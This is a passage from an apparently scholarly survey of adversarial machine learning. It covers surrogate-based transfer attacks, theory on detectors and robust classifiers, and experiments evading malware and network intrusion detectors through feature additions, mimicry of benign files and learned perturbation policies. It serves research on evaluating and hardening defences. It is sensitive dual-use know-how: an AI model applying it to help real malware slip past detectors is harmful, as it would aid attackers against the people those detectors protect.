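The attacker cannot see ∇ℓ. Under an L2 budget they take a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient instead, so δ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖₂. Substituting this gives

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker steps along ∇ℓ itself. The cosine is then 1 and the rise is ε‖∇ℓ‖₂, which is the upper bound for any attacker with that budget.

Suppose the target's gradient has size 4, the budget is 0.5, and the cosine of the angle θ between the surrogate's and target's gradients is 0.25. The surrogate attacker raises the loss by 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, while an attacker with full knowledge would raise it by 2.0. To match that, the surrogate attacker needs a budget of 2.0, four times as large. In general, they need 1/cos θ times the budget, and if the cosine is zero or negative, no budget is enough.

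The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so being easy to fool doesn't by itself make a surrogate better. A larger gradient in the target helps every attacker equally. Strong regularisation (a penalty during training that keeps a model simple) tends to shrink the target's gradient, which makes the target harder to attack whether or not the attacker has full knowledge of it.

The cosine is the right measure only for L2. The two linear filters from earlier, the surrogate with weights (2, −1, 1) and the target with weights (2, −1, −1), have a cosine of 4/6, so under L2 an attacker using the surrogate needs 1.5 times the white-box budget. Under L∞ the attacker needs twice the budget, because following the surrogate's signs lowers the target's score by 2ε instead of 4ε. Under L1 the best attack changes only the feature with the largest weight, which is the first feature in both filters,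 so the attacker needs only the white-box budget.

### The variance of the surrogate's loss

Optimisation effort does not appear in the formula, because on a linear loss a single step already finds the best point. On a curved loss, an attacker who keeps optimising may climb a peak that exists only in the surrogate. Demontis's group therefore add a third factor, the variance of the surrogate's loss when its training data change:

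V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])².

The averages are taken over surrogates trained on different datasets from the same source. The group computes V at the original input, but the danger is easier to see at the altered input. The losses below are invented, for two adversarial samples on three such surrogates. The attacker has only the first surrogate.

| Sample | Attacker's surrogate | Second surrogate | Third surrogate | Mean | Variance |
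|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| B | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.51 |

With two classes and cross-entropy loss, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer. Sample A fools all three models, while sample B fools only the surrogate it was made on. An attacker who judges samples by that surrogate will prefer B, and the harder they optimise, the more likely they are to find it.

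This third factor comes from an argument about local peaks, not from the linear formula. It predicts that more steps help transfer if they lead to a peak that models trained on similar data share, and hurt it if the peak is specific to one model. In the longer transfer attacks by Suya's group, extra steps helped against ordinary targets but soon stopped helping against a hardened one.

### Tests on digits and Android malware

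Demontis's group tested the three factors on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, sent no queries to the target, and repeated the experiment ten times with different splits. They used six learning algorithms, including support vector machines (SVMs), small neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained a simple and a complex version of each, with similar accuracy on unaltered images. The random forests served only as targets, because they have no gradient for the attack to follow.

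For every algorithm tested, the simple version had smaller input gradients and was more robust to white-box attack than the complex version. Gradient size is a guide to vulnerability only within one algorithm, because the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the most vulnerable.

Gradient alignment allowed comparisons across algorithms. Where the surrogate's and target's gradients pointed in similar directions, the perturbations made on the two models were also similar, and the transfer attack caused a larger share of the damage that a white-box attack would cause. An evaluator can compute the alignment without running any attack, but the calculation requires the target's gradient, which a real attacker doesn't have.

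Simple models also made better surrogates on average, and their losses varied less when the training data changed. They worked about as well when trained on only 20% of the surrogate data. But samples needed larger changes to evade the simple models than the complex ones, because the complex models' irregular losses left misclassified inputs closer to the original image. An observer who judges samples by the size of the change would therefore more easily detect those made with the surrogates that transfer better.

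The second test used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android applications. Each application is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The researchers kept the 5,000 most informative features and let the attacker add up to 30 to a malicious application but remove none. They measured how many of 1,000 malicious applications got past detectors set to flag 0.5% of legitimate ones. The main findings on complexity, variance and alignment also held in this test.

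Random forests were the exception. On digits, attacks from most other models fooled them with small changes. One tree classified a digit as an eight if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross some such threshold in every tree. The forests were much more robust on malware, because the attacker could change only a few features and rarely affected enough trees. Their robustness depended on the permitted changes, which one would not have predicted from model complexity alone.

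### Where the linear approximation fails

The linear formula is reliable if the changes are small, or if the loss has little curvature, as in strongly regularised models. It can fail for the earlier curved score s(a, b) = 0.3 − a − b + 8ab, which the attacker wants to make negative. The gradient at the starting point predicts that raising both features by 0.3 will lower the score to −0.3, but the actual score is 0.42.

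This error can reach σε²/2, where ε is the L2 length of the change and σ is the curvature, the largest rate at which the gradient changes along any direction. Here σ is 8 and ε is 0.424, so the limit is 0.72, which equals the gap between −0.3 and 0.42. Doubling the budget doubles the gain that the linear formula predicts but quadruples the possible error. The formula is therefore least reliable for attackers with large budgets, who are also best able to compensate for a poor surrogate.

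The white-box upper bound can also fail. In poisoning experiments by Demontis's group, samples made on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than samples made on the target. The group attributes this to smoother surrogates, on which the search gets stuck less often, and cites earlier evidence of the same effect in evasion attacks. A fully informed attacker therefore has another reason to consider a surrogate.

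*TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that resist transfer, derives a lower bound on how often samples transfer. The bound rises with the similarity of the two models' gradients and loosens as the models become less smooth. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tightens it with a local measure of curvature. Its bound uses the lowest gradient similarity anywhere in the data, so a few inputs with badly aligned gradients could make it too weak to guarantee anything in practice.

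Zhang, Hu and colleagues use the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's to explain how adversarial training affects transfer. A surrogate trained on slightly perturbed adversarial samples gives better transfer than an ordinary one, but a surrogate trained on strongly perturbed samples loses this advantage. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, adversarial training steadily made the surrogate smoother and its gradients less like the target's. The gain in smoothness mattered more when the training perturbations were small, and the loss of similarity mattered more when they were large. The researchers suggest that adversarial training in effect teaches the surrogate a different data distribution from the one the target learned. Their result partly conflicts with the advice to use the simplest, smoothest surrogate, but it fits the original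 formula, in which alignment can outweigh everything else.

### Ranking attackers by knowledge

The cosine measures the effect of missing knowledge but doesn't determine which attackers know more. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, describe an attacker's knowledge with information oracles, imaginary machines that answer the attacker's questions. One oracle returns the target's parameters, another returns its scores for a chosen input, and another returns only its label. An oracle can also limit how many questions the attacker asks.

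One oracle dominates another if an efficient procedure can convert the first's answers into the second's for every input. Scores dominate labels because the attacker can pick the class with the highest score, but the reverse fails because two models can assign the same label to every input and still give different scores for some. The parameters dominate the scores and architecture together because the attacker can run the model. The reverse fails for nonlinear models, where many sets of parameters fit any finite number of answers. For a linear filter, an attacker can recover the weights with a few queries, as the earlier example showed.

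Many attackers cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose one attacker can query the target for scores but does not know its architecture, while another knows the architecture but cannot send queries. Neither can work out what the other knows, but an attacker with both kinds of access dominates them. An attacker with the parameters but no data is likewise unranked against one with the training data but no parameters. Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw these relations as Hasse diagrams, one each for knowledge of the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. Lines lead down from each oracle to those it dominates, and unranked oracles sit on separate branches.

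The order ranks attackers only by what they know, so it cannot compare a white-box attacker who has a small budget with a surrogate attacker who has a large one. Under the linear approximation, the cosine makes that comparison possible. The order also doesn't account for how well an attack uses what the attacker knows.

#### Stealth as a failure to distinguish

Fenaux and Kerschbaum borrow their definition of stealth from cryptography. A distinguisher D examines an input and outputs 1 for "adversarial" or 0 for "benign". Its advantage is

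ζ = |Pr(D = 1 on adversarial samples) − Pr(D = 1 on benign inputs)|.

A detector's advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of normal inputs has an advantage of 0.89. If the advantage is zero, the samples are indistinguishable. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider requiring zero advantage too strict in practice. They call samples stealthy if the advantage shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/n, up to a constant factor, where n is the total number of benign and adversarial samples.

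The weaker condition is still very demanding. If a detector flags 2% of attacks and 1% of normal inputs, its advantage stays at 0.01 however many samples there are, so the attacks eventually fail the condition. A single experiment also can't check the condition, because it concerns what happens as n grows. The useful part of the definition is that stealth, like detectability, is always relative to a particular observer.

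In the accompanying game, the attacker wins only if the distinguisher D misses the sample and the model then misclassifies it. The attacker may also have their own version of the distinguisher, D′, and can test samples on it before submitting one. This defines the detector-aware attacker precisely, and a D′ that differs from D represents partial knowledge of the detector. But the attacks the paper compares face a much simpler D, which only limits the size of the change, so any sample within that limit counts as undetected.

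#### What the pooled results show

To measure the value of each kind of knowledge, Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected published results for untargeted attacks on two image datasets. The table gives error rates under attack for undefended models. "Training method" means all or part of the target's training procedure.

| What the attacker knows or can query | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible architectures, training data, training method | 72–93% | 93% |
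| Possible architectures, unrelated data, training method | – | 47% |
| Labels from queries | 99% | – |
| Scores from queries | 99% | 100% |
| Parameters, in some cases with data | 96–100% | 100% |

They conclude that knowledge of the data and training can largely replace knowledge of the model. On CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack came within 7.3 percentage points of the best white-box attack. The attack that used unrelated data did far worse, which suggests to them that the training data matter most.

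The controlled digit tests by Demontis's group support part of this conclusion. Their surrogates worked with a modest amount of data from the same source and without any of the target's own training images, so similar data may be enough.

The pooled figures cannot isolate the effect of knowledge, because the attacks differed in many other ways. On ImageNet, one transfer attack could change each pixel by 10/256 and another could rewrite 1,024 pixels completely. Fenaux and Kerschbaum report that a third had no stated budget. They also left a fourth transfer attack out of their conclusions. It had more data than the others but reached only 19% on the one model they could compare. The 47% on CIFAR-10 comes from a single custom network, so the network or the algorithm may explain it as well as the data do. Where papers did not report accuracy on unaltered images, Fenaux and Kerschbaum took it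 from other papers.

The comparison on defended CIFAR-10 models is even weaker. The summary gives the transfer attack an average error rate of 47.5%, above the 42% for two white-box attacks, but the five underlying rates average 42.5%. Four of the five models were defended with ensemble adversarial training, which uses samples made on other models. The fifth was trained on PGD samples made on the model itself, and there the transfer attack reached only 21.6%, compared with an ordinary error rate of 12.9%. The white-box attacks were tested on a different set of hardened models, where they reached between 34% and 47%. The apparent tie is therefore weak evidence of how far access to data can replace access to the model's parameters when the target is well defended.

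### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that, with unlimited computing time, the difference between detection and correct classification is at most a factor of two in distance. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag an input as adversarial, without identifying its correct class.

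He treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an original input x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered input within ε, either rejects it or names the right class. From any such detector one can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the submitted input. If it accepts the input, output its label.
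2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the submission for an input that the detector accepts, and output that label.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find another input first, but that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the answer is correct.

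A one-feature example shows why the distance halves. A detector labels values below 0.4 "legitimate" and values above 0.6 "malicious", and rejects everything between. A legitimate input at 0.35 is safe at ε = 0.2, because the attacker can raise it only to 0.55, which the detector rejects. If the attacker moves it by 0.1, to 0.45, the new classifier searches from 0.35 to 0.55, finds accepted values below 0.4 and correctly answers "legitimate". If the attacker moves it by 0.2, to 0.55, the classifier searches from 0.45 to 0.65, finds accepted values only above 0.6 and wrongly answers "malicious".

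The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. It may also reject some unaltered inputs, so its ordinary accuracy can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

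The constructed classifier is impractical because it has to search around an input for one that a deep network accepts, which is intractable. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. According to Tramèr, lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation, so it would be surprising if computation alone improved a classifier a great deal.

#### Testing claims about detectors

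A claim about a detector at distance ε is therefore also a claim about a classifier at ε/2, and researchers know much more about what robust classifiers can do. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. The figures reported for one of them imply 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9. By the reduction, a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45 should exist, but the best classifier known in 2021 reached only 30% at that distance. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any then known, though none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification.

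Another detector supposedly withstood L2 changes of up to 8.9 on MNIST. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often just swap in an image of a different digit.

Most of these papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against an attacker who adapts to the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), some with attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

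Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, provide a rough check on the factor of two. One certified classifier kept 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a separate certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier kept 33% and the detector 32%. Tramèr notes that the reduction means less here, because unlimited computation would certainly help to certify a classifier.

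The theorem leaves detection possible and does not prove any particular claim false. A detector may be robust at twice the distance of the best classifier without contradicting any known result. It may also catch most attacks by people who don't know it is there, since the theorem concerns the worst input within ε. Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not carry over to detectors, because the classifier constructed from a detector is slow. The theorem covers only single inputs, so it sets no limit on monitoring a user's queries.

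For a detector-aware attacker, a larger budget can never make the best attack easier to detect, because every smaller change remains available. An attacker relying on a surrogate model has less freedom. If the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is 0.25, the attacker needs a change four times as large as in a white-box attack for the same effect, and a smaller change would not transfer. Theory alone cannot determine whether a detector will catch the larger change, because robustness up to some distance guarantees nothing beyond it.

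The proof also requires a true distance. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, is not a true distance, because two small patches in different places do not add up to one small patch. Rules that let malware authors add features but not remove them cause a similar problem. To undo an attack, the constructed classifier would have to search among programs with features removed, and some of those lack features of the original. The attacker could not have produced those programs, so a detector's robustness to additions does not guarantee anything about how it labels them.

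## Experiments on malware and network-traffic detectors

Attackers have much less freedom to alter malicious programs and network packets than images. They can change each pixel of an image independently and still have an image, but an altered program must still run, an altered packet must still reach its destination, and both must still do their damage.

### Changes that keep the attack working

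An attack in feature space edits the list of features that a detector reads from a program, while an attack in problem space edits the program itself. Gradients can be computed only for the list, and the best change to the list may not correspond to any working program. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) repeats four standard requirements for a problem-space attack: the changes must be feasible in practice, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, it must look realistic on manual inspection, and the changes must survive the target's preprocessing. Malware authors can therefore add features more freely than they can remove them.

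*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes further constraints on network traffic. Some features are flags that can only be on or off. Others, such as the number of bytes the target sends back, depend on the receiving system. Many features also depend on each other, so the attacker cannot make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Editing a packet to change one feature often changes others, which may help or hurt the attack.

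Sometimes the constraints leave no successful attack at all. Take a detector with four yes-or-no features and the score

s = 3a + 2b − c − d − 1,

where a positive score means "malicious". The malware has features a and b but not c and d, so it scores 4. An attacker who can only add features can add c and d, which lowers the score to 2, and the detector still blocks the program. In feature space the attacker could also delete a and reach −1. But if a is the function that does the damage, the resulting program is harmless.

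*Phantomware* (2026) argues that if a detector flags every variant of a program that still works, no algorithm can produce a successful sample, however much computation it uses. This proves that such a case is possible, but doesn't show that any existing detector has achieved it. Most of the experiments on malware produced samples that evaded detection.

### Adding keywords to malicious PDF files

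Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They varied both the attacker's knowledge and the number of permitted changes. Each feature counted how often one structural keyword occurred in the file. Removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The attack solves

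x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰,

where x⁰ is the original file, ĝ is the detector's score or the attacker's estimate of it, and the distance d is the total number of keywords added. The attacker pushes the score as low as the budget allows. A sample that only just crossed the boundary would be easy to stop, because the defender could adjust the threshold slightly.

The perfect-knowledge attacker had the trained detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but had to train a surrogate on other files. The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, and repeatedly split them into 500 for training and 500 for testing. Each surrogate learned from only 100 files, labelled by querying the target detector. Using the true labels instead gave similar results, so the queries contributed little.

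The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate files and raised d_max from 0 to 50 to produce a security evaluation curve. The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. An SVM with a curved boundary was more secure. The attacker with limited knowledge succeeded almost as often as the one with perfect knowledge.

This is early evidence that a small surrogate can be enough, but the attacker's 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training files. A real attacker's files might differ more from the target's.

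The neural networks appeared much more robust than the SVMs, but this was partly because of a weakness in the attack. The networks' scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Allowing more changes therefore did not help the attacker.

#### Moving towards benign files

Biggio's group had a second reason to distrust the plain gradient. A classifier learns little about regions where it has seen few files, so a low score there may be an accident of the surrogate, and the target may still flag the sample. The group therefore added a mimicry term, which rewards samples that lie close to known benign files:

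F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The xᵢ are n benign files, and the attacker minimises F instead of ĝ. The function k equals 1 when the sample matches a benign file exactly and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. The width h sets how quickly k falls, and λ sets how much the attacker values resemblance to benign files over a low score.

The PDF experiment used k = exp(−d/h), with λ = 500, h = 10 and at most 50 benign files. When all 50 are used, a benign file that matches exactly lowers F by 10, one that is ten keywords away lowers it by 3.7, and one that is thirty keywords away lowers it by 0.5.

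Mimicry requires more changes, because moving towards benign files is rarely the fastest way to lower the score. It reduced the success rate against the linear SVM, which the plain attack already evaded easily. It helped against one of the curved SVMs, where the plain search could get stuck at a point that did not evade the detector. For both kinds of attacker, it helped most against neural networks, because the benign files gave the search a direction when the gradient did not, so much of the networks' apparent robustness had come from a poor search.

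The effect of mimicry is easy to see in a test on handwritten digits, where the attack altered a 3 so that a linear SVM classified it as a 7. The altered image looked like a mixture of the two digits when the attack used mimicry, but little like a 7 when it didn't.

The number of changes matters less here than one might expect, because the defender has no original PDF for comparison and can judge only whether the submitted file looks unusual. A mimicry sample may look more normal than a sample with fewer changes. Biggio and colleagues suggest drawing the detector's boundary tightly around the legitimate files, so that the attacker has to imitate them closely. Close imitation may be impossible for a file that must also carry a working exploit, but the tighter boundary would probably cause more false alarms.

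### Knowledge and hardening in Android malware detection

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested whether a defender could force the attacker to make more changes. They attacked the Drebin detector, a linear SVM trained on the Android collection that the group later used in its transfer study. They kept 10,000 yes-or-no features, trained each detector on 30,000 applications, and gave the attacker another 30,000 from the same collection. The five scenarios range from an attacker with no knowledge to one with full knowledge.

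| Scenario | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| Zero-effort | Nothing, and the malware stays unaltered |
| Obfuscation | Nothing, but a commercial tool disguises the code |
| Mimicry | The features, with separate data on malware and benign applications |
| Limited knowledge | The same, plus the learning algorithm |
| Perfect knowledge | The trained detector |

In the last three scenarios, the attacker could add any feature and, in some cases, also remove features of the code. They could never remove features from the manifest, the file in which an application declares its permissions and components.

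Large changes made without knowledge of the detector did little to help malware evade it. The obfuscation tool could encrypt almost all of an application's classes, yet every detector still caught at least 90% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Most of the obfuscations did not affect the features that Drebin examines. With perfect knowledge of the detector, the attacker needed to change only two features to reduce the standard SVM's detection rate to 60%.

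The hardened version, Sec-SVM, limits the size of every weight during training. If the largest weight has size w, changing K features can lower the score by at most Kw. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so changing two features could lower the score by up to 5 in the first but only 1 in the second. Limiting the weights is a more direct way to even them out than the heuristics other researchers had used.

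The perfect-knowledge attacker had to change 15 features to lower Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%. The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, but 15 is 7.5 times 2. Sec-SVM detected slightly less of the unaltered malware than the standard SVM did.

The attack mostly added features against the standard SVM but mostly removed them against the hardened Sec-SVM. Removing features from a real application is harder than adding them, because one mistake can stop the program from running. The count of 15 may therefore understate the benefit of hardening, since the attack algorithm edits feature lists and treats additions and removals as equally easy.

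Mimicry was less effective than the attacks that relied on more knowledge. But after many changes, the malware's features became almost indistinguishable from those of benign applications, even though the attacker had removed nothing from the manifest. Because no classifier can separate two groups with the same features, Demontis and colleagues blame this weakness on the choice of features, not the learning algorithm. Weight limits increase the number of changes the attacker needs, but if the attacker can make that many, the defender must find features that are harder to imitate.

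### Attacks on working malware in 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks start from the program instead of the feature list. *Tarallo* (2025) targets detectors that run a program and analyse the sequence of system functions it calls. The attack succeeded 99% of the time in feature space and up to 99% of the time in problem space, where the attacker must produce a real program, and the malware kept working. In the best case, this requirement barely reduced the attack's success rate, but the "up to" figure doesn't show how much it did so in other cases.

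McFadden and colleagues distinguish an attacker's capability set, the changes available to the attacker, from the strategy, the rule for choosing among them. They gave every attack they compared the same capability set of code fragments from benign Android applications. Adding these fragments leaves the malware's original behaviour intact.

The REPLICANT attack learns its strategy by trial and error on a surrogate detector. At each step, one part of its policy decides whether to submit the program to the detector or alter it further. If the program needs further changes, another part picks the fragment to add. The target detector returns only a label, "benign" or "malicious", and was trained on different data from the surrogate.

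REPLICANT had an average success rate of 78.8% across seven detectors and three feature sets. This was a relative improvement of 20.9% to 39.2% over the strongest earlier attacks, which implies that their success rates were roughly 57% to 65%. All the attacks were allowed the same changes, so REPLICANT's gain came from using them better.

McFadden's group also tested transfer with REPLICANT, but transferred the policy instead of finished samples, so that it built new samples for the target. Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, this raised the success rate by a relative 82% compared with reusing the samples that had fooled the surrogate. Some of the gain may come from querying the target, since the policy can react to the labels it returns. A method can therefore transfer well even where its individual samples do not, but its queries expose the attacker to monitoring.

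The group then used a white-box version of REPLICANT for adversarial training. The resulting detector held the success rate of two white-box attacks below 17%. A detector trained on the older of those attacks, APG, was more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT as the REPLICANT-trained detector, so training on the stronger attack gave better protection. But this protection was partly specific to the changes used in training, and it weakened when the attacker could make others.

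### What a network attacker can realistically know

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and alerts an administrator to anything suspicious. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay unnoticed. They describe the attacker's "power" over five elements of the detector and ask how much of each an outsider could obtain in practice.

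| Element | Most realistic attacker | Assumption that is hard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No access | Reads or changes the data |
| Feature set | Guesses some features from experience | Knows every feature |
| Detection model | No knowledge | Knows the trained parameters |
| Feedback | None | Unlimited queries with clear answers |
| Manipulation | Alters the traffic | Alters feature values directly |

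As the feedback row shows, attackers get much less feedback from an intrusion detector than from a commercial image classifier. The classifier returns an answer to whoever submits the image, while the detector sends its alerts to the administrator. The attacker may learn something if the system automatically blocks suspicious traffic, but each query is itself suspicious traffic that other defences can notice. Spreading the queries over days or weeks makes them less conspicuous but prolongs the attack. An attacker could also buy the same commercial product and test it privately, if they can find out which product the target uses and reproduce its configuration.

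Most published attacks assumed much more than this. Apruzzese and colleagues tabulated about 40 attack settings from work up to March 2021, and the attacker altered real traffic in only five of them. Many papers gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model or unlimited queries, and only a few recent ones limited queries. Much of the early work used traffic data from 1999.

The attacks still worked under more realistic conditions. In the 2019 study by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, which the review considers most realistic, the attacker knew only some of the features and received no feedback. Altering the packets' contents still reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. In another study from that year, an attacker who could query the detector evaded it in almost 80% of cases with a few dozen queries. The two studies used different data and detectors, so the difference between their results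 does not measure the value of feedback.

### Whether such attacks are practical

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research published since 2022 and concluded that most of it still assumes too powerful an attacker. By their definition, a practical attack needs no knowledge of the model's internals, alters real traffic, and preserves both the connection and its malicious purpose. They found three approaches with some promise, each with a serious drawback:

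- An attacker with no knowledge or feedback can add random padding to packets. This is easy and keeps the traffic valid, but the changes sometimes make it easier to detect than the original.
- An attacker can try to infer the detector's reaction from indirect signs, such as response times and processor load. These signs also vary with network load and hardware, and collecting enough of them takes long enough for someone to notice.
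- An attacker can train a surrogate on traffic captured from infected machines and rely on transfer. The example they examined assumed access to half of the target's training data, which they consider unrealistic.

Their objection to the surrogate attack is about the amount of data it needs. Biggio's group needed only a fifth as many files as the target had, and none of the target's own training files. They tested PDF files and simple classifiers, so their result weakens the objection but doesn't refute it for network traffic.

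#### Keeping altered traffic realistic

One of their complaints is that researchers rarely check whether altered traffic would still work. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) designed the Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) to address part of this problem. In *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, they distinguish two kinds of constraint. Domain constraints, such as the rules of a communication protocol, apply to all traffic. Class-specific constraints apply to one kind of attack. For example, a flood of requests meant to overload a server must keep the characteristics of a flood.

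A2PM learns both from examples and needs to know the features but not the model. For an ordinary numerical feature, it records the minimum m and maximum M within the sample's class, and changes the value by

P = (M − m)·r,

where r is usually a random number between 0.1 and 0.3. If connections in one class of attack last between 2 and 12 seconds, the change is between 1 and 3 seconds, and the method keeps the result within the original range. For features that depend on each other, it records which combinations of values occur together and replaces the whole combination at once. It can also hold some features fixed. Because it uses no gradients, it works on random forests as well as neural networks.

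A2PM keeps a sample within the observed range of its own malicious class, whereas Biggio's mimicry term pulls it towards benign data. A2PM's samples are therefore more likely to remain working attacks, but the detector has also seen similar attacks in training.

Vitorino's later thesis, *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (2023), reports that A2PM's changes respected both kinds of constraint on data from an office network and from networks of connected devices. It also stresses that fooling the detector does not guarantee a successful cyber-attack. The original study judged realism by comparing altered traffic records with the originals. This is weaker evidence than sending the traffic and observing whether the attack works, because a record can have plausible values even if no packets could produce it.

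A2PM also needs feedback from the model. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) altered malicious traffic for up to 30 attempts, stopping early if the model misclassified all of it. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) used the same procedure with a limit of 15. Someone must check the model's output after each attempt to know whether to continue. A defender testing their own detector can do that, but an outsider usually cannot. The method therefore addresses the objection that adversarial traffic is unrealistic better than the objection that outsiders could not produce it.

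#### Daily retraining

elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that an attacker's knowledge quickly goes out of date, because operators retrain their detectors as traffic changes. They tested this with white-box attacks in feature space. The attacker computed gradients on one day and used them against that day's detector and against the versions retrained one and two days later. The retraining data contained no adversarial samples. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

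| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear SVM | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The recovery is large but incomplete. After two days, the first network still missed about 14% of the malicious traffic, compared with almost none before the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the recovery to the shift in the model's weights, which leaves the old changes pointing in the wrong direction.

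One round of retraining removed the whole effect for the linear SVM, which is hard to reconcile with the PDF experiment. In that experiment, changes computed on a linear surrogate trained on entirely different files worked nearly as well as changes computed on the target. The experiments differ in their data, permitted changes and attacks, and the new day's traffic may have moved the boundary much more than a fresh sample of similar PDF files would.

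The test also covers only three days of data recorded in 2018, and the attacks were optimised against a single version of the detector. An attacker who expected retraining could leave a larger margin or use several surrogates. Random padding uses no gradients, so elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on it, though it is less reliable even without retraining.

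## Experiments on transfer between image classifiers

Most of the validity problems with malware don't arise with images, so researchers can more easily vary one part of the attacker's strength, such as the number of steps or the budget, while holding the rest fixed.

### Single-step and iterative attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that iterative attacks are more effective than single-step ones against the model used to generate them but transfer less well. They used four related ImageNet classifiers: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third version with a different activation function, and Inception v4. Every attack had an L∞ limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. FGSM took one step, and the basic iterative method (another name for I-FGSM) took 20 steps of size 1. A third attack took 20 steps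 towards the class to which the surrogate gave the lowest probability.

The table shows error rates for samples made on one copy of Inception v3 and tested on the other.

| Attack | Surrogate | Other copy, all samples | Other copy, only samples that fooled the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

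The last column describes an attacker who tests samples on the surrogate and submits only those that fool it. FGSM led the basic iterative method by 10 to 21 points on that measure across the 12 pairs of surrogate and target, compared with 1 to 10 points over all samples. The all-samples figures also count images that the target would misclassify without any alteration, which is about 22% of images for Inception v3. The third attack changed the objective as well as the number of steps, so comparing the first two rows is a fairer test of the effect of the number of steps.

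Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, but they did not test this. The earlier curved score shows how it could happen. Let the surrogate be s(a, b) = 0.3 − a − b + 8ab and the target be t(a, b) = 0.3 − a − b, which has the same slopes at a = b = 0 but no 8ab term. Each feature may change by up to 0.3, and a negative score fools the model. PGD starts from (0.15, 0.05), as before.

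| Attack | Altered features (a, b) | Surrogate score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.42 | −0.30 |
| PGD, 1 step | (0.25, −0.05) | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| PGD, 2 steps | (0.30, −0.15) | −0.21 | 0.15 |
| PGD, 3 steps | (0.30, −0.25) | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| PGD, 4 steps | (0.30, −0.30) | −0.42 | 0.30 |

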